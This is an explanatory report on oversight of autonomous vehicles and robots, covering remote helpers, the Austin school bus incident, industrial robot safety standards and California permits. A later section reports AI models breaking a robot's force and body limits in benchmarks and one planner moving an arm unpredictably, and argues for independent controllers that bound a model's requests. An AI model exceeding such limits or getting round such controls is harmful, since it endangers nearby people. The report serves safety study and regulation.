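In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote helpers. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's trucks follow a helper's suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Markey's office published this reply with other companies' letters and compared the answers in its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which gives some further figures on delay.

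| Company | What helpers may do | Remote driving | Location | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | No | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car forward or back | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed |
| Aurora | Advise | No | Texas and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed |
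| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | No | Ann Arbor | 100 to 140 |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | United States | 200 |

The distinction between advice and control is less clear than it appears in the table. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained helper move a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder, at 2 miles per hour and with fixed steering angles. The helper decides that the car should move and roughly where, but Waymo does not call this remote driving. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

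Robotaxi operations already use roles, least privilege and enforcement points, as office software does, at least to control which employee may send which kind of instruction. Waymo limits each helper's account to the functions that person has passed a test for, and helpers have no access to the system that enforces these limits. Tesla's software assigns helpers to requests, so they cannot connect to a car whenever they like. They must identify themselves with a hardware key, and they can start direct control only when the car is stationary.

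These controls do not ensure that an instruction is correct, so the companies rely on the vehicle's ability to reject bad advice. Waymo's letter describes a car that received a suggested path around an obstacle but waited because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. The car could overrule the helper because it had its own, more recent evidence.

### Is there a helper for every car?

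Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reports that about 70 helpers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The helpers wait in a pool for requests and do not watch the cars. Answering a request typically takes seconds, after which the helper returns to the pool.

This arrangement works only if a car detects that it needs help. If the car misreads a scene with high confidence, it doesn't send a question, so no person checks the scene. Remote assistance of this kind therefore depends on the monitors in the previous section and is a poor substitute for them.

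Prompt remote help also depends on cars needing it at different times. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds, an invented figure, and all 70 helpers are free. If ten cars ask at once, each gets an answer in 30 seconds. If 800 ask at once, the last gets its answer after about six minutes. A backlog like this left some Waymo cars standing in the road during the San Francisco power cut. More helpers would shorten the queue, but a company that employed enough for a blackout would have most of them idle on ordinary days.

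Markey's office focuses on a different delay, the time a signal takes to travel between car and helper. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. For remote assistance, it found no research or federal standard that identifies a dangerous delay. A car moving at 30 miles per hour covers about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters much more to someone who is steering than to someone who takes five seconds to study a picture and answer a question. By the time the answer arrives, the picture is already more than five seconds old, so the car has to check whether the answer still fits.

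All seven companies declined to give the senator the most useful figure, which is how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo wrote that the number of requests per mile has fallen and that the raw count reveals little, because the cars resolve most questions themselves. That objection is fair, but Waymo could publish how often an answer changed what a car did. Without such a figure, outsiders cannot tell whether one helper for every 43 cars is enough.

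### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus signaling this way and to remain stopped. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes what followed in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

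An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the school bus. The Waymo sent its remote helpers the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before a helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

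The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the order of events shows that the car behaved correctly until it received the answer. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the mistake was not unusual on that street, but a robotaxi company can repeat an error across thousands of cars.

Markey's office treats the incident as a reason to doubt that cars reject dangerous advice, and asks whether the helper had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection was to blame. The lack of a license seems an unlikely explanation, because Waymo's helpers without US licenses work in the Philippines and this one was in Michigan. A slow connection also seems unlikely, because the bus was standing still and a picture a quarter of a second old would have looked much the same.

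The weakness more likely lies in the kind of question the car asked. In Waymo's cyclist example, the car could check the suggested path against what its sensors detected. In Austin, the car asked because it was unsure what it was looking at, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply. The helper's "No" answered a factual question but had the effect of giving the car permission to go, even though Waymo describes its helpers as advisers and no remote helper has the authority to let a car pass a loading school bus.

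One remedy is for the car to stay stopped after a single "Yes" but require stronger evidence for a "No", such as a second helper's agreement or a clear view of the stop arms folded against the bus. Waiting another 20 seconds does little harm, while passing a bus could kill a child. Two helpers would not be fully independent, since both might look at the same dark or badly angled picture.

Remote helpers are only part of the school bus problem. The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars and Atlanta's public schools another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for a software update that it said it had finished installing in mid-November. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found that most of the incidents happened after that, and in November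 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The January incident suggests checking the remote helpers' answers, because better detection software does not help if the car then requests help from a person and gets the wrong answer.

Helpers can also be useful after a mistake. The same month, a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. The NTSB reports that a helper called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb.

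### Who answers for the decision?

In the United States, no federal standard governs remote assistance, so each company largely decides in its own procedures what a remote helper may do. The first version of the new UN rules doesn't address remote assistance either, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. But Germany and the United Kingdom have created legal roles.

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires driverless vehicles to have a technical supervisor, who must be able to switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres remotely. Hans and Walter note that the supervisor is responsible for compliance with traffic law but doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly.

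If a driverless van meets a broken-down truck and can pass only by crossing a solid line, it may not decide to cross on its own. It has to stop, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data allow a judgment and crossing the line would not endanger traffic. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the van must refuse it and remain in, or move to, a minimal risk condition.

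Either side can therefore block a dangerous manoeuvre, and neither can carry out the exception alone. This is similar to a rule in office software that one employee requests a payment and another approves it. Under the German procedure, the Austin supervisor would have had to judge whether passing the bus was safe, instead of whether its signals were on. This might not have prevented the error, since a person who overlooks the lights may also judge the pass to be safe.

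The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 distinguishes between trips with and without a responsible person on board. This person, called the user-in-charge, is in a position to drive but is not driving. While the system is engaged, they are generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. On trips without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle. A separate company, the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives.

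| Role | May order | Must do or refuse | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical supervisor (Germany) | Switching off the driving function, or a manoeuvre the vehicle has proposed | Refuse a manoeuvre that endangers traffic or that the data are too poor to judge | Mistakes in these duties, for which the vehicle's keeper must carry insurance |
| User-in-charge (UK) | A return to manual driving | Take over after a transition demand | Their own driving, failure to take over in time, and duties such as insurance |
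| Licensed operator (UK) | Depends on regulations and the license | Detect and respond to problems during a trip | The quality of its oversight |

The German rule makes it easier to find out who approved a particular manoeuvre, because the supervisor is a person with a defined decision to make. The British operator is normally a company that has to organize the work, so the British rule makes it easier to hold a company responsible for having too few helpers, which no individual helper could have prevented.

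The user-in-charge has a deadline rather than a list of orders to refuse. Their immunity ends when the transition period runs out, even if they have not touched the wheel. The slow drivers in the simulator studies would then be legally responsible for a car they were not yet ready to control. Whether that is fair depends on how long the transition period is and how well the car gets their attention.

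The UK also keeps approval of the technology separate from the legal status of the car. Under an earlier law, a vehicle counts as driving itself if no individual controls it or needs to monitor it, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Cars approved under Regulation 157 whose ODD includes the UK should meet this test, but the agency reviews each case before the government lists the cars as self-driving.

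### When an officer raises a hand

Police officers and road workers, unlike remote helpers, can lawfully direct a driver to ignore a red light, use the wrong side of the road or turn back. An automated vehicle has to recognize such a person and interpret the instruction, and it may have to leave its planned route to follow it.

Regulation 157 already requires a car to respond to emergency and enforcement vehicles. In April, the UK submitted a more detailed proposal to the talks on the new UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The proposal would require every automated driving system to include ways to detect and respond to instructions from "road safety agents", such as instructions to pull over, give way, avoid a certain road or stop after a collision. An agent might give them with lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs.

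The countries and organizations disagree about how much of this the vehicle must do itself. The British text would let a manufacturer use other means, such as remote intervention or allowing the officer to get in and drive. A change request summarized by GlobalAutoRegs would make the system responsible for responding as well as detecting. It would also delete the examples of remote intervention, because that subject is already being discussed in the second phase of the talks. Another proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would count a handover to the person in the driver's seat as a proper response.

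Making the system responsible for the response is stricter, and it avoids the wait for a remote helper. An officer at a crash needs the car to move immediately, and the queue for helpers is likely to be longest when much of a city is in trouble. But the vehicle may not be able to respond as required. It has to notice the person, recognize their role, interpret the gesture and work out whether the gesture is meant for it or for the car behind. If each of these steps succeeded 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed together only about 81 percent of the time.

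Recognizing whether someone holds a role is the hardest part to compare with office software. A lock or payment system can check a credential, but anyone can buy a reflective vest. A prankster or thief can direct a car that obeys everyone in a vest, while a car that requires proof may fail to respond to a real road worker waving it away from a hole. Human drivers face the same problem and mostly rely on context, such as a patrol car with its lights on or a row of cones.

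The risk also depends on the instruction. Stopping for someone posing as an officer usually causes some delay, so a car can reasonably obey a signal to stop on weak evidence. An instruction to cross into oncoming traffic needs stronger evidence, and a remote helper could look at the scene or speak to the officer before the car moves. Waymo's most experienced helpers already deal with the police after a collision. Some cities might prefer to send closures and diversions digitally, with a signature that the car can verify, but an officer who has just arrived at a crash will not have had time to issue one.

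Even a genuine order can be one the vehicle can't follow, for example if an officer directs a robotaxi onto a gravel track that its ODD excludes. The car then needs a way to signal that it can't comply, and somebody has to be able to move it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA has listed interactions with emergency responders as a possible chapter of its new voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until July 2027.

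## How are limits set for robots that work near people?

Engineers build limits on speed, force and space into a robot's controls and surroundings, and check them before it starts work, because there is no time to ask a supervisor what the robot should do when a person comes close. Someone who steps up to a factory robot can be within its reach in less than one second, whereas the driver of a level 3 car normally has at least ten seconds to take over.

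### Why the limit belongs to the application

The main international standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, last revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer sells it, usually an arm with no tool or task. Part 2 covers the robot application, which also includes the tool, the parts it handles, the task program and the surrounding machinery.

BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, illustrates the difference with a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, and a large box of paper tissues, which is harmless. The same arm could carry either, so nobody can determine the risk from the arm alone. The company that puts the application together, called the integrator, has to assess the whole application.

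For the same reason, the standard avoids the term "collaborative robot". Manufacturers use that name for light robot arms sold for work without a fence, but under the standard only an application can be collaborative. Suppose a workshop buys an arm that stops when it touches someone. With a soft rubber gripper, it may be safe to work beside. If the workshop then fits a knife, the arm still stops at the same force, but the blade cuts the person before contact reaches that force.

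The 2011 edition covered the robot and its tool, but only implied that the parts, the intended use and the safeguards belonged in the assessment, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

A validated application, like an operational design domain (ODD), records the conditions for which somebody has checked a design. It does not give anyone the right to use the robot. Part 2 applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, where the people near the robot are working adults. It does not cover delivery robots on sidewalks or robots in hospitals and homes.

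### Who can start the robot and who can stop it

ISO 10218 relies on safety functions, which are control system functions that reduce a particular risk and could increase it if they fail. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by the robot safety specialist Matthias Umbreit, gives the default requirements for four of them.

| Safety function | When the standard requires it | Effect | Default reliability |
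|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Always | Stops all hazardous functions | PL c |
| Protective stop | Always | Stops the hazardous functions that a protective device controls | PL d |
| Enabling function | Under certain conditions | Triggers a protective stop | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Always | Holds the robot to a set speed of at most 250 millimetres per second | PL d |

PL stands for performance level, a reliability grade from a (lowest) to e (highest). A PL d function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and a PL c function less than three. A designer can choose a different level but has to justify it with a fuller risk assessment. PL b is usually enough for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard.

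The emergency stop has a lower grade than the protective stop, probably because designers cannot count on a person noticing the danger and reaching a button. A protective stop happens automatically, for example when somebody opens a gate or breaks a light beam.

The operating mode determines which functions matter most. In automatic mode, the robot runs its program while safeguards protect people. In manual mode, a worker stands close to the arm to teach it a movement or clear a jam, and the arm moves at reduced speed. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that the mode selector should lock in each position and each position should allow only one mode. Access codes can replace a key. This part of the standard is similar to role-based access control, since a code can reserve a mode for trained staff.

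When a robot arm is in manual mode, the worker usually holds an enabling device, a switch with three positions. The arm can move only while the worker keeps the switch in the middle position, and it stops if the worker lets go or clenches the switch in fright. The worker's permission therefore lasts only while the worker keeps giving it, and it ends without any decision if the worker faints.

The standard also calls for a single point of control. While a worker inside the fence holds the control panel, nobody outside can start the robot from another one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery in general, has the same rule but exempts stop controls, so only one person at a time can start the machine, but anyone at a control position can stop it. Releasing an emergency stop must only make a restart possible, not trigger one. It makes sense to restrict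 starting more than stopping, because a needless start can crush someone, while a needless stop only wastes a few minutes.

Sometimes a worker has to run a machine with a guard open, for instance to see why parts keep jamming. The Regulation then requires the mode selector to do four things at once:

- switch off all other modes
- allow dangerous movement only while the worker holds down a control
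- allow it only under conditions that reduce the risk
- prevent anyone from triggering dangerous movement through the machine's sensors

Limits on space work in a similar way. Engineers call the region an arm can reach its maximum space, which might extend 1.3 metres in every direction. Mechanical stops or safety-rated software confine the arm to a smaller restricted space, and the program normally uses only part of that. A fence or sensors protect the safeguarded space, which surrounds all of this. A programming error can send the arm to the wrong place within the restricted space, but not beyond it.

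### How far away must a person stay?

When people work close to a moving robot, an integrator can choose among three main methods. Two of these are hand-guided control, in which the worker leads the robot's arm by hand, and power and force limiting, in which the arm may touch people, but only gently enough not to injure them. The standard sets separate limits for pressure, which matters most with sharp edges, and for force, which matters most with broad surfaces. It also distinguishes between trapping a worker's hand against a table and pushing a worker's upper arm aside, because the trapped hand cannot escape.

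The third method, speed and separation monitoring, aims to stop the robot before a person reaches it. A scanner measures the distance, and the robot stops if the person comes too close. The geofence formula in an earlier section assumed a fixed line. Here the line is a person who may be walking toward the robot, so the formula needs another term:

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + v_r × t_s / 2 + C

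S is the separation at which the stop must begin. The speeds of the person and the robot are v_h and v_r. The reaction time t_r runs from detection to the start of braking, and the stopping time t_s is how long the braking takes. The four terms are:

1. **Human travel:** the person keeps walking until the robot has stopped.
2. **Robot travel before braking:** the robot continues at full speed while the system reacts.
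3. **Braking distance:** if the robot slows evenly, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed.
4. **Allowances (C):** these cover errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot, and how far someone can reach in before the scanner detects them.

Suppose a person and a robot move toward each other, the person at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that safety engineers commonly assume, and the robot at 1.0 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, and the allowances come to 0.3 metres. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The robot covers 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. With the allowances, the required separation is 1.19 metres.

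The next table repeats the calculation at other speeds, assuming that the robot always brakes equally hard.

| Robot speed (m/s) | Stopping time (s) | Human travel (m) | Robot before braking (m) | Braking (m) | Allowances (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 1.67 |

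The formula assumes the worst case, in which the person and the robot move straight toward each other. A real arm may not slow evenly, so an integrator should use measured stopping times and distances.

### When somebody speeds up the robot

Suppose the integrator validates the robot at 1.0 metre per second and sets the scanner to stop it when someone comes within 1.19 metres. Months later, a technician raises the speed to 1.5 metres per second to meet a production target and tells nobody. The scanner should now stop the robot when someone is 1.67 metres away, but it is still set to 1.19 metres.

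Even if the scanner measures perfectly and the person does not reach forward, the robot and the person would collide about 0.45 seconds after the scanner detects the person, with the robot still moving at about 0.33 metres per second. Half of the 48-centimetre shortfall arises because the faster robot takes longer to stop, so the person walks farther in that time.

In this example, the scanner triggers at its set distance and the robot follows its program, so no equipment has failed. A changed speed is hard to see, unlike a guard that workers have tied open.

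A safety-rated speed limit would have exposed the change. If the integrator had set one at 1.0 metre per second, the safety controller would have stopped the arm as soon as it went faster, regardless of the programmed speed. To run it faster, the technician would have had to change a safety setting, and ISO 10218-2 has separate requirements for validating those. The protection fails if the integrator leaves the limit at 2 metres per second and calculates the distance from the programmed speed. It is safer to calculate the distance from the highest speed the controller allows.

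A heavier part can cause the same problem even if the robot's speed stays the same. If the extra weight raises the stopping time at 1.0 metre per second from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the necessary distance grows from 1.19 to 1.61 metres.

The EU Regulation requires control systems to prevent changes to settings that could create a hazard, whether an operator or the machine itself makes them. It also requires a five-year log of interventions and safety software versions. However, its category for major later changes, "substantial modification", covers only unplanned changes that affect safety and require new guards, protective devices or measures for stability and strength. If the workshop could make the faster robot safe again just by enlarging the scanner's field, the speed increase might not qualify.

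### Robots that drive around the building

A fixed arm has one set of surroundings, but a mobile robot may pass through several in a minute. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, deals with this by dividing a site into zones:

- In an **operating zone**, people may walk about. The truck must detect them, and there must be enough clearance for them to avoid being crushed.
- In an **operating hazard zone**, the clearance or the detection is not good enough, so the site needs markings and the truck needs extra measures, such as warnings and a lower speed.
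- In a **restricted zone**, only authorized people may enter.
- In a **confined zone**, a barrier keeps people out while trucks run, and opening its gate stops them.

The zones make the site's owner partly responsible for the truck's safety. If staff move a shelf half a metre closer to the truck's path, an operating zone may become an operating hazard zone, even though the truck hasn't changed. As with the faster arm, the truck is then running on settings that were checked under different conditions.

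The EU Regulation treats "autonomous mobile machinery" similarly. Such a machine must work in an enclosed zone, or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. The instructions for use must describe its intended travel area, working areas and danger zones, which amounts to a short ODD.

The Regulation also limits what a remote supervisor may do. Where relevant, the machine must have a "supervisory function" that sends the supervisor information and alerts. The supervisor can use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These orders are possible only when the machine's protective devices are working and the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly.

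This is much less power than Waymo and Tesla give their remote staff. A warehouse supervisor could not use the supervisory function to make a robot squeeze past a pallet, because the robot must perform its safety functions by itself even when it receives a remote order.

The supervisor does not have to watch all the time, but the machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. If a lost data connection counts as inactivity, a network failure could stop every robot in a warehouse. That is less dangerous than robotaxis stopping on a ring road, though a stopped robot could still block a fire exit. The Regulation requires that a lost connection not create a hazard, so designers have to plan where the robots stop.

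These rules apply from January 20, 2027, when the Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. They do not cover cars or farm tractors, except for machinery mounted on them. Since September 7, 2026, a robot that follows ISO 10218 has been presumed to meet the directive's corresponding requirements, according to IBF Solutions.

### A robot that falls when it stops

Braking a fixed arm and cutting power to its motors usually makes it safe, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone. If a rigid rod 1.7 metres tall tips over from upright, its top hits the ground at about 7 metres per second, 28 times the reduced speed limit for an industrial arm. A humanoid that bends its knees or braces itself would probably land more slowly, but it could still land on a person 1.19 metres away.

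No existing standard fully covers this risk in factories. According to a proposal published by BSI, ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that have to balance, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, a standard for service robots, does not apply in industrial settings.

The proposal led to ISO 25785-1, which is meant to cover industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", including two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled machines. According to ISO, it had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026, meaning the responsible committee was still reviewing the text. Novanta, a sensor and motor company that takes part in the work, writes in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 and follows a three-year timeline, which would put the finished standard in about mid-2028.

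Little in the draft is settled yet beyond its scope. It covers robots in workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it will not apply to a humanoid that folds laundry in a home. A second part will set requirements for integrating these robots into an application, which matters because an arm's safety depends heavily on its tool and task. Other industrial mobile robots, such as wheeled ones that stay upright without power, have their own working draft at ISO.

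The European Regulation already requires that a machine be stable and that a power failure not create a hazard. Manufacturers of humanoids therefore have to deal with falls, although there is not yet a finished international standard for doing so.

The robot could crouch or sit before it cuts its power, much as the simulated excavator in the first section made another movement before stopping. This takes time and a reserve of energy. The robot could instead stay standing under power while a separate system checks that it does not move. The Regulation allows this kind of stop, but the stop does not help if the fault is in the balance control itself. A factory could also keep people farther away than the robot can fall. This is the simplest protection, but it gives up much of the benefit of a robot that can work in spaces built for people.

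Manufacturers are also moving ahead before new standards are written. China had developed more than 400 humanoid models by July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), and a government program aims to be able to deploy them at a scale of 10,000 by the end of the year. In August, the industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028, covering safety, testing and unique identifiers for individual robots.

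### Rules about meaning

An integrator can assess a traditional application because the robot's parts and movements are known in advance. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language is harder to assess. If it is told to clear a table, it may find objects that nobody listed beforehand, such as a steak knife, a candle or medicine.

Developers therefore add rules about what objects and actions mean. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on Google DeepMind's robot models, calls this "semantic safety" and says it covers countless commonsense constraints in places where people live and work. In its layered approach, the model reasons about safety before it acts, and separate lower-level systems handle physical safety, such as avoiding collisions.

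The layers deal with different dangers, as these invented examples show:

| What the robot does | Speed, force and distance limits | Rules about meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly hands a child a bottle of drain cleaner | All met | Should prevent it |
| Swings a cup of water toward an adult too fast | Should slow or stop the arm | All met |
| Places a hot pan gently on a plastic tray | All met | Should prevent it |

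*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a set of benchmarks that Google DeepMind researchers built to test whether models understand such dangers. In one part, the model reads descriptions of scenes based on real injuries and judges how severe the most likely injury would be before and after a given action. Another part shows videos in which a danger develops. A third gives the model the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use, and tests whether the model's choices stay within them.

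The most worrying result came from the third part, where every major model broke the limits in at least 30 percent of cases when it had to consider the robot's body, the physics and an image together, according to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots that summarizes the findings. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025. The researchers got a better result by further training a model to reason before answering.

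Newer models probably do better. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a reasoning model for robots that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. IT Brief UK reported that the company called it its safest robotics model so far on the benchmark. That claim only compares the model with its predecessors, and a manufacturer deciding whether to rely on it would need to know how often it still fails.

A benchmark score also does not guarantee that a model can safely control a real arm. *LEASH* (November 2026) tested a method for making robots safer when a general AI model plans their actions. The researchers ran 3,312 simulations covering 92 tasks, with four planners including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Luna. They then tested the method on a physical arm with a two-finger gripper, but excluded GPT-6 Luna to protect the robot and its operators because it had moved the arm unpredictably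 in preliminary tests.

### Can the rules replace the safety functions?

The most obvious obstacle is reliability. If a future model made one decision per second and one dangerous mistake in every 10,000 decisions, it would make a dangerous mistake about every three hours. A safety function at PL d is allowed less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The gap is enormous, although the two figures are not fully comparable, because a mistaken decision hurts someone only if a person is in the way, and a failed safety function matters only when somebody needs it. ASIMOV-2.0 states that the remaining gaps must close before AI systems can meet the standards that define such reliability levels.

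Response time is another obstacle. If a model took two seconds to recognize a person and order a stop, the robot in the first distance example would need about 6.1 metres of separation instead of 1.19. A laser scanner connected directly to a safety controller performs a much simpler task and can do it in a fraction of a second.

A model's behavior can also change when somebody rewrites its instructions or installs a new version. An engineer can test a speed limit of 1.0 metre per second once and lock it, but can't test every sentence a user might say to the robot.

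The model should request movements, and an independent safety controller should enforce the limits on them. If the model requests 1.5 metres per second and the limit is 1.0, the controller holds the arm to 1.0 or stops it. The arm therefore stays within the limit even if the model is wrong about the scene. The model still has to identify hazards such as drain cleaner, because the controller cannot recognize them.

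EU law allows machine learning in safety functions, but the Regulation puts safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning in its strictest category, which requires an outside body to assess them. It also requires the control systems of self-evolving machines to keep the machines within their defined task and movement space.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, changes how the AI Act applies to machinery. Under Articles 2 and 3, the Commission must write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the machinery rules. EUROGIP, a French organization that works on occupational risks, notes that the practical effect depends on what the Commission's later acts contain.

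Even a model that never made a mistake about danger would not settle what a robot is authorized to do. *ARC* points out that safety benchmarks for models do not address what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A model may correctly judge that a box of tablets is safe for an adult to hold, but that does not establish whether the pharmacy has allowed the robot to hand it to the person at the counter.

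## Who grants, narrows and withdraws permission to operate on public roads?

A public authority decides what an autonomous vehicle may do on public roads, whereas a pharmacy can decide for itself what a robot may do behind its counter. The authority usually starts from the operational design domain (ODD) that the manufacturer declares, and decides in which of the ODD's places and conditions the vehicle may run.

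### What a California permit contains

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted revised rules on April 28, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). A company first tests with a safety driver in the car, then without one, and finally applies for a deployment permit, which it needs to serve the public. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists what the application must include:

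- the ODD, with a certificate that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it
- any common conditions the vehicles cannot handle reliably, such as fog, wet roads or construction zones, and how they react to them
- results from at least 50,000 miles of automated driving on public roads throughout the intended ODD
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough
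- proof that the company has told local authorities which roads it will use, and when

Cities receive a notice, but the company does not need their consent. The DMV must approve a complete application if it concludes from the evidence that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury.

The resulting permit is a grant with a holder, a scope and conditions, but no end date. It lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer gives it up. Seven kinds of change need a new approval first:

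- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a rise of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed
- a new area
- the removal of a condition that the permit excludes
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours of operation

For these, the manufacturer normally has to submit an updated safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles.

Software updates are not on the list. A company can change how its cars react to traffic cones without a new approval, as long as none of the seven items changes. It can therefore install a safety fix quickly, but the software on the road a year later may differ greatly from what the DMV reviewed.

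The revised rules also allow driverless trucks on public roads, ending a ban on automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A truck manufacturer needs 500,000 test miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one, and its permit covers only specified routes. In August 2026, the Teamsters (2026), a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the truck rules repealed, arguing that the DMV had not properly studied the consequences before adopting them.

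The truck rules also cover official detours. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that the police may have to send a truck onto a road outside its ODD. Their instruction can give the truck the right to use that road, but if the detour conflicts with limits on the truck's height, length or weight, the manufacturer must make sure that the truck can park legally and that someone checks whether it can take the new route.

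### Several permissions for one trip

A robotaxi service in California needs approval from both the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the carrying of passengers. In November 2025, the DMV approved a larger area for Waymo. The company then announced plans for San Diego, which still depended on the CPUC's approval (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). On August 14, 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's approval, the CPUC approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for the larger area and a new vehicle (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

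Emergency officials can also close an area at short notice. Since July 1, 2026, a company with a deployment permit must direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message. The official who sends the message decides how long the closure lasts and can extend it. This duty comes from a 2024 state law, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

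The two-minute limit covers only the company's instruction to its cars, which may take longer to leave. A car moving at 30 miles per hour covers a mile in two minutes, so it could enter a closed area before it receives the order. Cars that are already stuck may be unable to leave, as during the San Francisco power cut. For such cases, the company must answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, and its remote workers must be able to immobilize a car, have it move as an official directs or let the official move it. These duties cover level 4 and 5 vehicles under 10,001 pounds, which excludes heavy trucks.

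A robotaxi may therefore carry a paying passenger only where all of these permissions overlap:

Permitted(x, t) ⇔ x ∈ ODD ∩ D ∩ P, and x ∉ E(t)

Here x is a trip and t is the time. D is the set of trips the DMV permit covers, P is the set the commission allows, and E(t) is the set that emergency closures rule out at that time. The following invented trips show how each part can fail:

| Trip | Inside the ODD | DMV permit | CPUC permission | Emergency closure | May it run? |
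|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ride across town | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A ride in a new area before the CPUC has approved service there | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A ride on a type of road that the DMV has excluded | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| A ride past a warehouse fire | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### How other governments divide the decision

Governments differ in who must apply, what they must prove and how precisely the permission describes a place.

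| Scheme | Who applies to whom | Main evidence | What the permission specifies | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The manufacturer, to the DMV | Safety case and test miles | Areas, road types, speed, hours and excluded conditions | The DMV approves expansions and can impose restrictions |
| United Kingdom | The company that will answer for the driving, to the transport secretary | Evidence that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Each self-driving feature, with its locations and circumstances | The transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw it |
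| Germany | The manufacturer, to the federal motor authority, and the vehicle's keeper, to a state authority | Technical documents and a risk assessment, then the suitability of the area | A vehicle type, then a defined operating area | A new area needs a new approval |
| China's national pilot | A carmaker and the vehicles' user, through a city to the national ministries | Safety tests and a plan for the trial | A model, with limits on roads and speed | The ministries can suspend or end a trial |
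| UN draft regulation | The manufacturer, to a national approval authority | Audit of safety management, safety case, and track and road tests | A driving system, with the ODD its manufacturer describes | The authority reviews changes and can extend the approval |

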